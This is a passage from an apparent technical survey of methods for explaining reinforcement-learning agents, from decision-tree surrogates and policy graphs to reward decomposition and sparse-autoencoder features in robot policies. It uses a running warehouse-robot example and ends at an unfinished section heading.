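Step 4 samples states in proportion to the weight V(s) − min Q(s,a), which is the network's expected return minus that of the worst available action. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the algorithm to several agents, gives this formula. At the wet junction, the warehouse robot can expect 14 points if it takes the corridor and 11 if it takes the ledge, so the weight is 3. Halfway along the corridor, where the worst it can do is waste one move, the weight is 1. Relative to this corridor state, the junction therefore appears in the tree's training data three times as often as it would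 without the weights.

This helps, but the trees often still perform worse than the network. In tests reported in *DiPRL* (2026), VIPER's trees matched the network on CartPole but scored 164 against its 283 on LunarLander, and 0.55 against its 0.97 on DoorKey, a puzzle that requires finding a key and opening a door. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also found that VIPER did not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

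One response is to stop imitating the network. *SPOT* (2025) argues for optimising the tree directly for reward, and *DiPRL* trains readable programs directly, making them gradually more discrete so that the final conversion doesn't ruin them. Either method may well produce a better controller, but a tree or program that never imitated the network is a different policy, so it doesn't explain the network to anyone who still plans to deploy it.

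In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) fitted decision trees of up to 1,024 leaves to ten trained agents. Most trees scored close to the agents they were fitted to, but the tree for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, earned 5,023 points against the agent's 8,898. Their program then removes the branches that the tree uses least, plays the game again, and accepts the cut only if the reward stays within set limits. If it rejects a batch of cuts, it halves the batch and tries again, so that one essential branch doesn't prevent the removal of the useless ones around it.

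For CartPole, the program went from eight leaves to six without loss. On a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, the tree earned 90% of the teacher's reward with 1,024 leaves, 52% with 121 and 78% with 32. Scores varied so much between episodes that these differences may be mostly noise.

This procedure checks the pruned tree's reward but not whether the tree agrees with the network. A pruned tree can therefore pass the check even if it differs from the policy it is supposed to explain. Pruning by frequency of use also tends to remove rare cases, which are often the ones people ask about.

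Size limits what a tree can explain. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trees limited to a depth of 15 had about 1,800 decision nodes for each agent. Nobody can take in a whole policy of that size, but a person can follow the path behind one decision, which has at most 15 tests. Length mattered less in that paper because the trees were meant for a program to check. Allowing uneven trees saves some space. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compared trees of 3 to 31 decision nodes and found that, given enough nodes, uneven trees came closer to the teacher's reward than full trees of the same size.

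### Graphs of what comes next

Rule lists and decision trees treat each decision separately, so a rule such as "I take the corridor when the ledge is wet" leaves out what the robot does next. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) summarises a policy as a graph whose nodes are groups of similar states and whose arrows show how likely the agent is to move from one group to another.

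Their program first groups the logged states by the action the agent takes. Within each group, it calculates how much each yes-or-no feature matters to the value of a state:

importance = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀p₁)

where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are their shares of the group. The program splits whichever group has the most important feature, and it repeats this until no feature's importance, ignoring the sign, exceeds a set limit. It then counts the moves between groups to get the probabilities on the arrows.

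Suppose a low battery lowers the average value from 14 to 10. If half the states in the group have a low battery, its importance is 4 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 2. If only one in a hundred does, its importance is 4 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.4, and the program may never split the group by battery level. A rare condition can therefore be left out of the graph even though it matters a great deal when it occurs.

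Topin and Veloso tested the method on an invented manufacturing task in which some items require others as parts. The graphs stayed small even when the task had over a billion states. When outcomes were certain, the graphs correctly predicted the agent's later actions. When outcomes were partly random, predictions became gradually less accurate for actions further ahead, because the method treats the next group as depending only on the current one.

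The nodes in these graphs had no descriptions in words. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) adds them. It clusters fewer than 500 logged steps with a tree that can be cut at different heights, then picks the height that minimises the sum of the error in predicted values, the uncertainty about the action within each group, and a penalty for each extra node. It labels each group with the user-supplied predicates that hold in more than a set share of the group's states.

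*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023), a longer account of the system, compares these labels with the output of Hayes and Shah's method. For one group of CartPole states, the older method again gave no explanation. The frequency threshold in CAPS guarantees a label but not an informative one, and part of the label for these states was that the cart is "either moving left or right", which rules out almost nothing.

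Liu and colleagues found that, in four of five tasks, their graphs matched the agent's actions about as often as, or more often than, two earlier kinds of graph. They point out that the predicates can't affect this result, because the program adds them after it has formed the groups. The score therefore applies only to the groups, and a graph with perfect fidelity could still have misleading predicates. Terra and colleagues avoid this problem by converting the text back into rules, so that vague wording lowers the score.

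### Who chooses the words

Hayes and Shah's method and CAPS both rely on people to supply their predicates, so human judgement still affects the explanation before the program runs. If nobody thinks of a predicate for a warning lamp, for example, the lamp can't appear in the explanation.

Thresholds taken from the data remove some of this dependence. In the antenna task, they gave an average F1 of 55.8, compared with 49.0 when the program split each input at its median. But the thresholds that best separate the agent's actions may not be the ones an engineer uses. Terra and colleagues give the example of an expert who calls a signal-quality ratio "high" above 13 decibels, although the agent's actions separate better at 10. An explanation that uses 10 describes the agent more accurately, but an engineer who reads "high" will think of 13. Printing the number next to the word would solve this,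 though it would make the sentence longer. The program also still chooses only among the inputs it receives, so if those are pixels, it has no meaningful features to choose from.

Some recent work adds more human judgement. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) extends policy graphs with hand-crafted "desires", each of which pairs a set of situations with suitable actions. For example, the desire to let a pedestrian cross covers situations with a crosswalk and a pedestrian ahead, and actions such as braking. The program works out which desires the car can be said to intend to fulfil at each node. Adding desires makes the graph much easier to talk about, but a car that brakes at crosswalks for some unrelated reason would fit the description just as well.

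### The same actions for different reasons

Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity describes only what the policy does. A program working from the warehouse robot's training logs could return "I take the corridor when the ledge is wet" with 100% fidelity, even though the robot responds to the lamp. Adding a predicate for the lamp wouldn't be enough to identify the right rule, since "wet" and "lamp lit" fit the log equally well. The program would also need records from days when only one of them was true.

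Dmitruka and Freivalds found a similar mismatch in the power grid. They shuffled the values of each input to see how much each policy depended on it. The network depended mostly on how heavily loaded the lines were, and on one line in particular. The tree depended mostly on which busbar (a connection point inside a substation) each piece of equipment was attached to. Its first test checks one such connection, and nearly 90% of the training samples end up at a single leaf that recommends the same switch.

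Dmitruka and Freivalds consider the tree easier to audit than the network because operators think in terms of connections. That is a good reason to deploy the tree, but not to use it to explain the network. An operator who read the tree would expect the network to do the same thing for as long as the connections stayed the same, even if a line became overloaded.

Dmitruka and Freivalds note that the shuffling test can mislead when inputs vary together. Connections and loads do, because switching a connection redirects the current. To find out which of them drives the network's choice, a researcher would have to change one while holding the other fixed, or examine the network's intermediate computations.

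## Explaining a choice by its expected consequences

A rule such as "I take the corridor when the ledge is wet" says when the robot makes a choice but not why. Someone who asks "Why the corridor and not the ledge?" probably wants to hear about the risk of a fall. An agent that estimates values has already taken that risk into account, but a Q value combines it with the other expected consequences in one number. The robot's Q values of 14 for the corridor and 11 for the ledge show which route it rates higher and by how much. They don't show whether falls, lost time or missed deliveries account for the difference.

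### Splitting the value into parts

In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed keeping the parts of this number separate. The designer names the kinds of reward, the agent learns an action value for each kind, and it picks the action with the highest total. To explain a preference, a program subtracts the values of the two actions part by part. Suppose an agent that steers a delivery van has to choose between routes A and B:

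| | Safety | Speed | Fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 6 | 2 | −1 | 7 |
| Route B | 3 | 4 | −2 | 5 |
| A minus B | +3 | −2 | +1 | +2 |

Route A is worse only in speed, by 2 points. The program lists A's advantages from the largest down and stops once they add up to more than the disadvantages. A's 3-point advantage in safety is already more than 2, so the program leaves fuel out. The resulting minimal sufficient explanation is that A is safer, and that this outweighs the lost speed. If B's speed score were 5.5, A's disadvantage would be 3.5, and the program would have to list both safety and fuel. Shortening the list matters more when the reward combines more than ten kinds of points, as it does for the agent OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2.

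These parts add up to the totals that the agent compares, whereas a surrogate only imitates the agent's choices. The differences therefore explain its preference exactly, provided that the parts all describe the same future behaviour. Each part is learned like an ordinary Q value, but only from its own kind of reward, and its estimate for the next state depends on which action comes next. An older method, hybrid reward architecture, updates each part using the next action that is best for that part's kind of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every part using the action with the highest total. They proved that, for agents that store their values in a table, the parts then converge to the correct values for the best policy.

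The difference appeared in a small grid world with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. Under the older method, the agent stood directly below a treasure chest and walked into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode. The method scored each move for treasure as if the agent would take the treasure a moment later, and for gold as if it would go and fetch the gold. Every move that put off the treasure therefore got credit for both, although the agent never collected either.

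The method also produced an unexpected explanation for an agent that had learned to land a spacecraft well. The agent's reward had eight parts, including a penalty for crashing and four "shaping" rewards, which are extra points that designers add to guide learning. When the agent fired its main engine near the landing pad, the minimal explanation consisted of the shaping rewards for low speed and for being close to the pad, although one would expect the crash penalty to dominate there. Saying that the agent fired the engine to avoid crashing would therefore have been plausible but mostly wrong.

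Three papers from 2025 build on this idea. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits each part by time, to show when the agent expects each reward. For the warehouse robot on a wet day, the ledge brings an expected 18 points from reaching the dock and −5 from falling, both on the second move, while the corridor brings the full 20 on the sixth.

*Strategy Masking* (2025) multiplies each part by an adjustable weight before the agent compares totals, mainly to control its behaviour. Changing the weights could also test an explanation. If the van's designer sets the safety weight to zero, route A scores 1 and route B scores 2, so the agent should switch to B.

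The method still requires splitting the reward into named components. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model does this by reading the reward function's code. That makes the method easier to apply to an existing industrial controller, but it presumably won't help where the reward is a single score from another neural network, with no separate terms in its code.

### Proving that the stated reasons are enough

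The term "minimal sufficient explanation" is older than reward decomposition. Khan, Poupart and Black used it in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2009) for an early automatic justification that comes with a guarantee. They explained planners, which calculate the best policy from a complete model of how each action changes the situation, rather than learning by trial and error. "Factored" means that named variables, such as the number of courses a student has completed, describe each state.

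For every situation that earns a reward, the program calculates λ, the expected number of times the agent will reach it. Later visits count for less if the planner discounts the future. The value of an action is the sum of λ × r over these situations, where r is the reward. Each product can fill a sentence template such as "this action is likely to take you to X about λ times".

The program then has to decide which sentences to include. It sorts the products by how much each would add to the explanation and adds them one at a time. For everything it leaves out, it assumes the lowest possible reward, r_min:

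guaranteed value = Σ λr (stated reasons) + Σ λr_min (omitted reasons)

The procedure stops adding reasons when the value they guarantee for the chosen action is higher than the value of every other action. The stated reasons then prove that the action is best, whatever the omitted ones contribute. Only the best action can pass this test, and unless it ties with another, it always passes once every reason is listed.

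Suppose the warehouse robot collects all its rewards at the end of a run. The corridor gives 20 points for reaching the dock, where the worst case is 0. It gives 0 for falls, where the worst case is −50, and −6 for moves, which is already the worst case. The explanation has to guarantee more than the 11 points of the wet ledge:

| Reasons stated | Guaranteed value of the corridor |
|---|---|
| None | 0 − 50 − 6 = −56 |
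| It avoids a fall | 0 + 0 − 6 = −6 |
| It avoids a fall and reaches the dock | 20 + 0 − 6 = 14 |

Khan's version requires two reasons here, while reward decomposition requires only one because the corridor's advantage in falls (5 points) outweighs its disadvantage in moves (4 points). Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that Khan's version is stricter and gives longer explanations because it assumes the worst case for whatever it omits, while theirs uses the agent's actual estimates.

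The explanations were short. Khan and colleagues tested a system that recommends university courses, where an explanation could include up to four reasons. One reason was enough in 134 cases, and the other 48 needed two. Explanations for a system that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands never needed more than 6 of 19 possible reasons. Choices between actions of similar value generally needed more reasons. The calculation took about one second for the course system, which has 117 million states but a simple reward, and four seconds for the handwashing system, which has far fewer states but more kinds of reward.

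The program's wording is less reliable than its arithmetic. Its text describes an action as reaching an outcome more often than any other action only if the margin is large, by default a factor of two. The corridor avoids a fall in every run and the wet ledge in nine out of ten, so the template would describe the corridor's chance of avoiding a fall as "as high as any other action". A reader would conclude that the routes are equally safe, although the difference in fall risk determines the choice.

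The proof also holds only within the model. If the planner has the wrong probability of slipping, it can prove that the wrong route is best. The proof justifies the choice but doesn't show what the robot responded to, so it would be the same whether that was the lamp or the water.

### Running the alternative

Users often have a specific alternative in mind, which may be a whole course of action. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, use the example of an agent crossing a grid with a forest, traps and a monster. The user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up. The method has four steps:

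1. The program turns the question into a second policy by adding a bonus to the agent's values for the actions that the user named. The bonus is big enough to tip the choice, and it fades as the agent gets further from its current state.
2. It runs both policies in a model of the environment.
3. Trained classifiers translate the states and outcomes into terms such as "next to the forest" or "in a trap".
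4. The program reports what happens under one policy but not under the other.

Because the second policy adds the bonus to the agent's own values, it can depart from the user's suggestion if another action has a higher total value. This makes the comparison more realistic, but the explanation may describe the consequences of a slightly different plan from the one the user asked about.

A bigger risk comes from following only the most probable run, a shortcut the method allows. On a wet day, the robot slips on the ledge only one time in ten, so the most probable run over it reaches the dock safely in two moves. The comparison would then show the ledge as quicker, with no drawback, and the robot's choice would look like a mistake. Simulating a thousand runs of each route would reveal about a hundred falls. Van der Waa and colleagues left tests on complex tasks to future work and raised concerns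 about the computation needed to simulate several policies.

*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) keeps the output short by explaining only critical states, where the best and worst actions differ by more than a set amount. At one square of the paper's map, going east leaves an expected 5.7 squares to travel and going south leaves 9.7, so the program explains that the robot goes east because this leads to the shortest route. It can also explain that east is more flexible, since it leaves four later options at critical points and south leaves two. Flexibility may be a good reason to go east, but it isn't why the planner chose east, because the robot's reward in this example counts only distance.

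### Tracing causes through a graph

Comparing outcomes does not show how the action leads to them. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, show this with a graph whose arrows mark which quantities affect which others, and through which action. In their simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, the number of workers affects the number of supply depots when the agent builds a depot. The number of depots affects the size of the army when the agent trains troops, and the size of the army affects how many enemy units and buildings it destroys.

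Suppose a player asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The program follows the arrows from each action to the goal and looks for the quantities that differ. The agent has one depot, while the best number in the model is three. The program answers that building a depot gives the agent more depots, and that the agent's goal is to destroy more units and buildings. To keep answers short, it mentions only the first and last links of a long chain.

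People draw the graph's arrows, and a program learns their strength from logged play by fitting an equation for each one. Madumal and colleagues tested the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. The best predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, where the agent had four actions, but only 56.9% for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous movements the method can't handle well. Saulières counts the hand-made graph as a shortcoming and describes a 2023 extension that doesn't need one.

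A graph learned automatically would still describe the game, not the agent. The StarCraft agent learned without such a graph, so the chain of causes in the explanation need not correspond to anything in its network. The goal in the explanation also comes from the graph. If someone drew a graph for CoinRun that ended in "coin collected", the explanation would be that the agent goes right to get the coin, which is the same mistake a human observer would make.

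A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), draws more directly on the agent's behaviour. When people wrote 240 explanations of agents playing StarCraft II, they mostly referred to a future action that depended on the current one. The method therefore uses a second network to predict a later action and builds chains of the form "A enables B, and B causes C". It also represents the agent's policy with a decision tree, which reintroduces the problems of surrogates.

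### Recording expectations during training

A simulation shows what is likely to happen, but the agent may have learned to expect something else. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that these expectations can't in general be recovered from a trained agent's values. For example, a value of 14 could come from a safe six-move route or from a two-move route with a 5.7% risk of a fall. Their proof uses a task with two equally good routes, where the starting value is the same whichever route the agent has learned to follow.

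Their solution is to keep a second record, the belief map H, throughout training. For each state and action, it stores how often the agent can expect to reach every later state and take each action there. Whenever the agent updates a Q value, the program makes the matching update to the map. Weighting the expected visits by their rewards then gives back the Q value:

Q(s,a) = Σ H(s,a; s′,a′) × R(s′,a′)

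where R is the reward for taking action a′ in state s′. For agents that use tables, Yau and colleagues proved that this equation holds at every point in training if both records start at zero. They call the map's contents the agent's intended outcomes, though they are just expected visits, including visits to outcomes that the agent would do better to avoid.

Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded hands, and it became too cautious, sticking early. Its belief map helps explain this caution because it shows that the agent put too much weight on going bust after taking another card. A simulation with fairly dealt cards would not reveal that error, since it gives the correct risk.

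The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, where a separate network learns the map from a random start. The map also grows quickly, because it needs an entry for every pair of present and future situations. Yau and colleagues consider the method best suited to small problems that are easy to draw, and suggest scaling it up by grouping states into human concepts.

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) also trains extra networks alongside the agent, but these record only the influence of each kind of reward. Each network, called an influence predictor, is trained on the agent's experience and one kind of reward. The training uses the size of the reward without its sign, so a penalty of 1 counts as an influence of 1. When a user suggests another route, the program simulates both routes, averages each predictor's output along each route,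 and writes, for example, that the alternative passes through areas influenced by the dangerous blue obstacles.

The first test of the predictors was in a simple grid world. A program that picked the action with the most positive and least negative influence matched the agent's choice 72% of the time, and 83% of the time in states where at least one influence was strong. One likely reason for the mismatches is that each predictor assumes the agent will next take the action that maximises that predictor's own reward, as in the hybrid reward architecture. The obstacle predictor therefore assumes the agent will head straight for an obstacle, so it measures how easily an agent trying to hit one could do so, rather than the risk that this agent will.

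The second test used Crafter, a survival game in which the agent had to make tools and dig for a diamond. Fifteen predictors each covered either one kind of achievement or the agent's health. Here, the predictors learned from the actions the agent actually took. Across nine runs, their combined values differed from the agent's own value estimates by an average of 3.13%. This close agreement suggests that the training worked, because correctly learned shares of the agent's future reward would add up to the total.

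The 3.13% error in the total is weaker evidence about the accuracy of the individual shares, on which the explanations depend. The diamond was worth 50 points and every other achievement at most 1. When the agent's estimate is 40, a 3.13% error is about 1.25 points, which is more than the reward for collecting wood or building a table. The predictors for these smaller rewards could be badly wrong without affecting the total much. Errors in different predictors can also cancel out.

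### Right about the agent, wrong about the world

The methods need different things and draw their expectations from different places:

| Method | What people must provide | Where the expectations come from |
|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | Named kinds of reward, before training | The values that the agent compares |
| Khan and colleagues' proofs | A full model with named variables | Calculation from the model |
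| Contrastive runs | A model or simulator, and terms for outcomes | Simulated runs |
| Causal graphs | The arrows of the graph | Equations fitted to logged play |
| Belief maps | Access to training | A record updated with the agent's values |
| Influence predictors | Named kinds of reward, access to training and a simulator | Extra networks |

An organisation that has a trained network but no record of its training can't use methods that need access to training unless it trains again from scratch. It can build a simulator, but a simulator predicts what would happen, which may differ from what the robot expects. Suppose someone leaves the warehouse lamp on over a dry ledge. The robot still values the ledge at 11 and takes the corridor. Reward decomposition would attribute this choice to the expected penalty for a fall. That accurately describes the robot's estimates, even though the ledge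 is safe enough to be worth 17.3. An accurate simulator would give the correct value for the ledge, but the robot's choice would then look inexplicable. A person deciding whether to follow the robot needs both figures, since the gap between them shows that its estimate is wrong.

Extra networks can fail in the opposite way, by predicting the world correctly while misrepresenting the agent. An influence predictor for falls learns from the same runs as the robot, but it could learn to respond to the water while the robot responds to the lamp. The two would agree throughout training. If the bulb then failed on a wet day, the predictor would correctly give a high risk for the ledge, but the robot would head straight for it. Any explanation based on the predictor would wrongly describe the robot as cautious.

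Separating an agent's actor and critic networks creates a similar gap. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends reward decomposition to many actor-critic agents to help designers find out why training goes wrong. But the decomposed value estimates come from the critic, while the actor chooses the action, and the two can learn different proxies for the goal, as they did in CoinRun.

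Even when an agent chooses actions by their values, as in Q-learning, splitting those values doesn't show whether the robot's 5-point loss for falls came from detecting the water or the lamp. A researcher can look at the features inside the network to find out.

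## Finding and naming the features inside the network

Attribution, the simplest way to study how a network uses its inputs, scores each input by how much the decision depended on it. More ambitious methods separate the network's internal activity into learned features and name each one. They then change a feature while the agent runs to test whether its name predicts the effect.

### Scoring the inputs

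For agents that play video games from the screen, attribution usually produces a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture. Some methods compute the derivative of the network's output with respect to each pixel. Others blur one small patch at a time and measure how much the policy's output changes, or paint over a whole object and measure the change in the Q values.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to make claims about an agent's behaviour. These papers made 46 such claims. Forty proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

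Atrey and colleagues then tested a well-known claim about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and the saliency map is bright around it, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should move with the tunnel. It did not when they shifted or mirrored the bricks in the game itself, and mirroring the ball and paddle as well didn't restore it. The agent may still aim at some tunnels, but the map is not evidence that it recognises tunnels in general.

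They recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, and then changing the game to test them. Blurring and masking the image to make these maps creates pictures the game would never show, and the network's response to those may mean little. A map also shows where something important is, but not what it is. If the warehouse lamp hung just above the ledge, a bright patch there could mean either the lamp or the water.

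*Verbal Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2019) describes how Wang, Yuan and colleagues tried to turn this kind of evidence into sentences. Their network looks at recent frames of Ms. Pac-Man and writes, word by word, which way the agent is moving and what it is chasing or avoiding. They trained it on about 21,000 example sentences, made by applying fixed rules, written by a group of people, to saliency maps of objects. They didn't want to use human commentary, as Ehsan and colleagues had done with Frogger, because the network would then learn how people interpret the agent.

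On new images, the best version named the right direction of movement 64% of the time, compared with 88% on the training images. So more than a third of its explanations for new images were wrong even about what the agent did. The sentence generator receives only the screen image, so it has to infer the action as well as the reason. The words "chasing" and "avoiding" come from the rules, which rely on the same kind of map that failed in Breakout.

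### Splitting activity into features

Recent work on robots looks inside the network instead. It mostly concerns vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and output movements of a robot arm. Two of them, OpenVLA and π0.5, appear in most of the studies below. Researchers usually fine-tune these policies on recorded demonstrations rather than training them by trial and error.

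Such a network processes its input as tokens, each of which can be a patch of the image, a word of the instruction or part of the coming movement. At each layer of OpenVLA, every token has an activation of 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the network represents more quantities than it has numbers and each number mixes several of them. Researchers call this superposition.

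A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature values, most of them zero:

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

W and b are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up one direction uᵢ for each feature:

x̂ = b′ + Σ αᵢuᵢ

Here αᵢ is the feature's strength, which is fᵢ times a learned scale. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

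loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the features used, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4), and the decoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can add 3 times the first to 4 times the second, or use 5 times the third. Both rebuild the activation exactly, but the penalty is 7λ for two features and 5λ for one. Training therefore favours giving each common pattern its own direction. Training uses no labels, so the directions it finds have no names.

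People usually name a feature by hand, collecting the situations in which it is strongest and writing down what they have in common. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, note that this is harder for robots than for language models. A language model's features can be matched to words, but a robot outputs movement, and checking a feature's effect means running the robot through a whole task.

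In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) named features by watching recordings. They looked for features with short bursts of activity that coincided with an event, such as a grasp, then checked whether the same event occurred when each feature was most active in the other recordings. They matched 95 of 120 randomly sampled features from the two policies to a recognisable event or scene.

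One feature in π0.5 was active when the gripper was above the object it was about to pick up. When the researchers added this feature's direction to the network's activity throughout a run, the robot hovered above the object without grasping it. Adding a feature for carrying made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. But many features with equally clear patterns of activity had little or no predictable effect when added.

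### Choosing a name by rule

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) replaces the person with a fixed rule. Its method, MIND, detects failures of vision-language-action policies and describes them using named features. Before looking at any feature, the researchers write a list of concepts. State concepts describe the situation, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts describe the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". In simulated tasks, the simulator records when each concept is true.

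MIND's autoencoder reads every token separately and has four times as many features as the layer has numbers, which makes 16,384 for OpenVLA. Only about 50 are active on a typical token. For each feature and concept, the program calculates two shares:

precision = (firings on which the concept is true) / (all firings of the feature)

recall = (firings on which the concept is true) / (all cases in which the concept is true)

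A concept is a candidate if its precision is at least 0.9, its recall is at least 0.05, and the feature has fired at least 50 times. The candidate with the highest recall becomes the name. For an invented feature that fires 200 times:

| Concept | True when the feature fires | True in total | Precision | Recall | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closing next | 188 | 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.19 | yes |
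| Gripper near the bowl | 150 | 2,500 | 0.75 | 0.06 | no |
| Bowl still on the table | 196 | 8,000 | 0.98 | 0.02 | no |

The recall requirement removes the last concept, which has high precision only because it is true most of the time. Strong activity often has a more specific meaning than weak activity, so the program tries four thresholds for counting a feature as firing, from any activity to 30% of the feature's maximum. The chosen threshold becomes part of the feature's name.

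The name must then meet the same requirements on recordings that weren't used to choose it. The feature must fire in at least five episodes, with no more than half of its firings in any one episode. For OpenVLA, the test recordings included new starting positions and a task that had not been used in any part of the method.

At the new starting positions, between 15 and 31 decision features and between 13 and 28 state features kept their names, depending on the set of tasks. No name survived when Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to single neurons, random directions or an untrained copy of OpenVLA, or when they shuffled the concept labels. For π0.5 in simulation, the autoencoder's features covered 42 to 53 concepts per task, while the raw activation values covered 13 to 16. Two autoencoders trained on OpenVLA from different random starts shared 81 to 83% of their named features, but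 only 73% of these shared features had the same name in both.

The recall requirement is lenient, so a feature named "gripper closing next" can miss up to 95% of the times the gripper closes. MIND's explanations depend on both which features fire and which don't. When this feature fires, the gripper is very likely about to close, but when it doesn't fire, that is much weaker evidence that the gripper won't close.

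### An early decision to close the gripper

Suppose a robot has to pick up a black bowl, and its gripper closes short of it. Someone watching can't tell whether the policy misjudged the position of the bowl or simply closed the gripper too early. Ahmed and colleagues show how features could separate the two with a toy example of six features. While the arm is still coming down, their strengths are (0.8, 0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0.5):

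| Feature | Kind | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Arm approaching the bowl | state | 0.8 |
| Gripper near the bowl | state | 0 |
| Gripper closing next | decision | 1.2 |
| Bowl grasped | state | 0 |
| Bowl lifted | state | 0 |
| Arm going down next | decision | 0.5 |

The network's activity indicates that the gripper is about to close, but not that it is near the bowl. If the policy had judged the bowl to be closer than it was, "gripper near the bowl" should also be active. MIND therefore reports an "early closure decision" rather than a misjudged position.

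To notice this during a run, the program keeps five numbers for each named feature. They record whether it is active now, how much of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames it was active for, and how often it has recently switched on or off. A formula adds these numbers up, each with a learned weight w, and raises an alarm if the total stays above a threshold for three frames. The gap between the current score s and the score s̄ of an average successful frame splits exactly into parts:

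s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

where zⱼ is one of the numbers and z̄ⱼ is its average over successful frames. Say "bowl grasped" is normally active for 60% of the last 64 frames, is now at zero, and has a weight of −2. It adds 1.2 points. If "gripper closing next" is normally active for 10% of the last 16 frames, is now at 50%, and has a weight of 3, it also adds 1.2. MIND ranks the concepts by these contributions, and a language model turns the result into a short note.

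This calculation explains the alarm exactly but doesn't explain the robot's movement. The weights reflect which patterns were associated with failure in past runs. The formula adds each feature's contribution separately, so it has no term for "closing while not near the bowl". That connection comes from reading the two features together afterwards.

In one real attempt with OpenVLA, the alarm came at step 66, 32 steps after the failure began. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30% of the evidence and a forward movement for 13%. The largest share, 32%, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame, which shows that something was unusual but not what it was. According to the note, the policy had "decided to close the gripper five times".

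A network can represent the bowl as within reach even when its "gripper near the bowl" feature is inactive. The note therefore goes further than the evidence when it reports that the policy did not represent a concept because that concept's features never activated. On a physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read each concept directly from the activation of π0.5. The probes found every concept, including those for which no feature had kept a name.

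The method works well as a failure alarm in simulation. For π0.5, it caught 99% of failures and gave a false alarm in 3% of successful attempts, compared with 95% and 6% for a monitor that used the full activation. On the physical robot, where operators stopped failing attempts early, the main monitor's results were too uncertain to rule out chance.

### Clamping a feature

Precision and recall show that a feature goes together with a concept, but the policy might not use the feature at all. To test this, Ahmed and colleagues clamp it. They hold it at 1.5 times its highest recorded value at every step of a run and count how often the robot moves in the way the name predicts. Some of the results for OpenVLA were:

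| Clamped concept and task set | No clamp | Feature clamped | Other features clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move along +x, Spatial | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Move along −y, Spatial | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| Turn, Goal | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| Move down, Spatial | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Move down, Object | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

For 12 of the 14 concepts tested, clamping raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. The exceptions were the two downward movements in the last rows, which needed several features clamped at once to reach 1.00. Clamping unrelated features or random directions raised the share by at most 0.08.

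That is strong evidence that these features can drive the arm, but weaker evidence that a feature caused a particular movement, since the clamp holds the feature above its normal range. A researcher could test this by switching the feature off at that moment to see whether the arm still moves. The 14 concepts all concern movements of the arm and don't include closing the gripper or being near the bowl, the two features that the "early closure decision" depends on.

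In π0.5, clamping a feature named for movement along +x instead reduced the share of such movement from 0.36 to 0.06. Clamping a feature loosely associated with −x raised the share to 1.00, and the robot, which had succeeded in every run without the clamp, failed in every run with it. Ahmed and colleagues calculated which change in the activation would push the arm towards +x. This change pointed away from every direction they had found that predicts +x, including those found by classifiers trained with labels, so the autoencoder is not the cause of the reversal.

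A feature can predict a movement and still oppose it. A car's brakes, for example, are often on when it is going downhill, but they slow it down. Something similar may be happening in π0.5, though the experiments don't show why. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the feature's name still identifies the quantity through which the policy acts. But "it moved right because its move-right feature came on" would be a false explanation if the feature was opposing that movement.

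### Why accurate notes name the wrong failure
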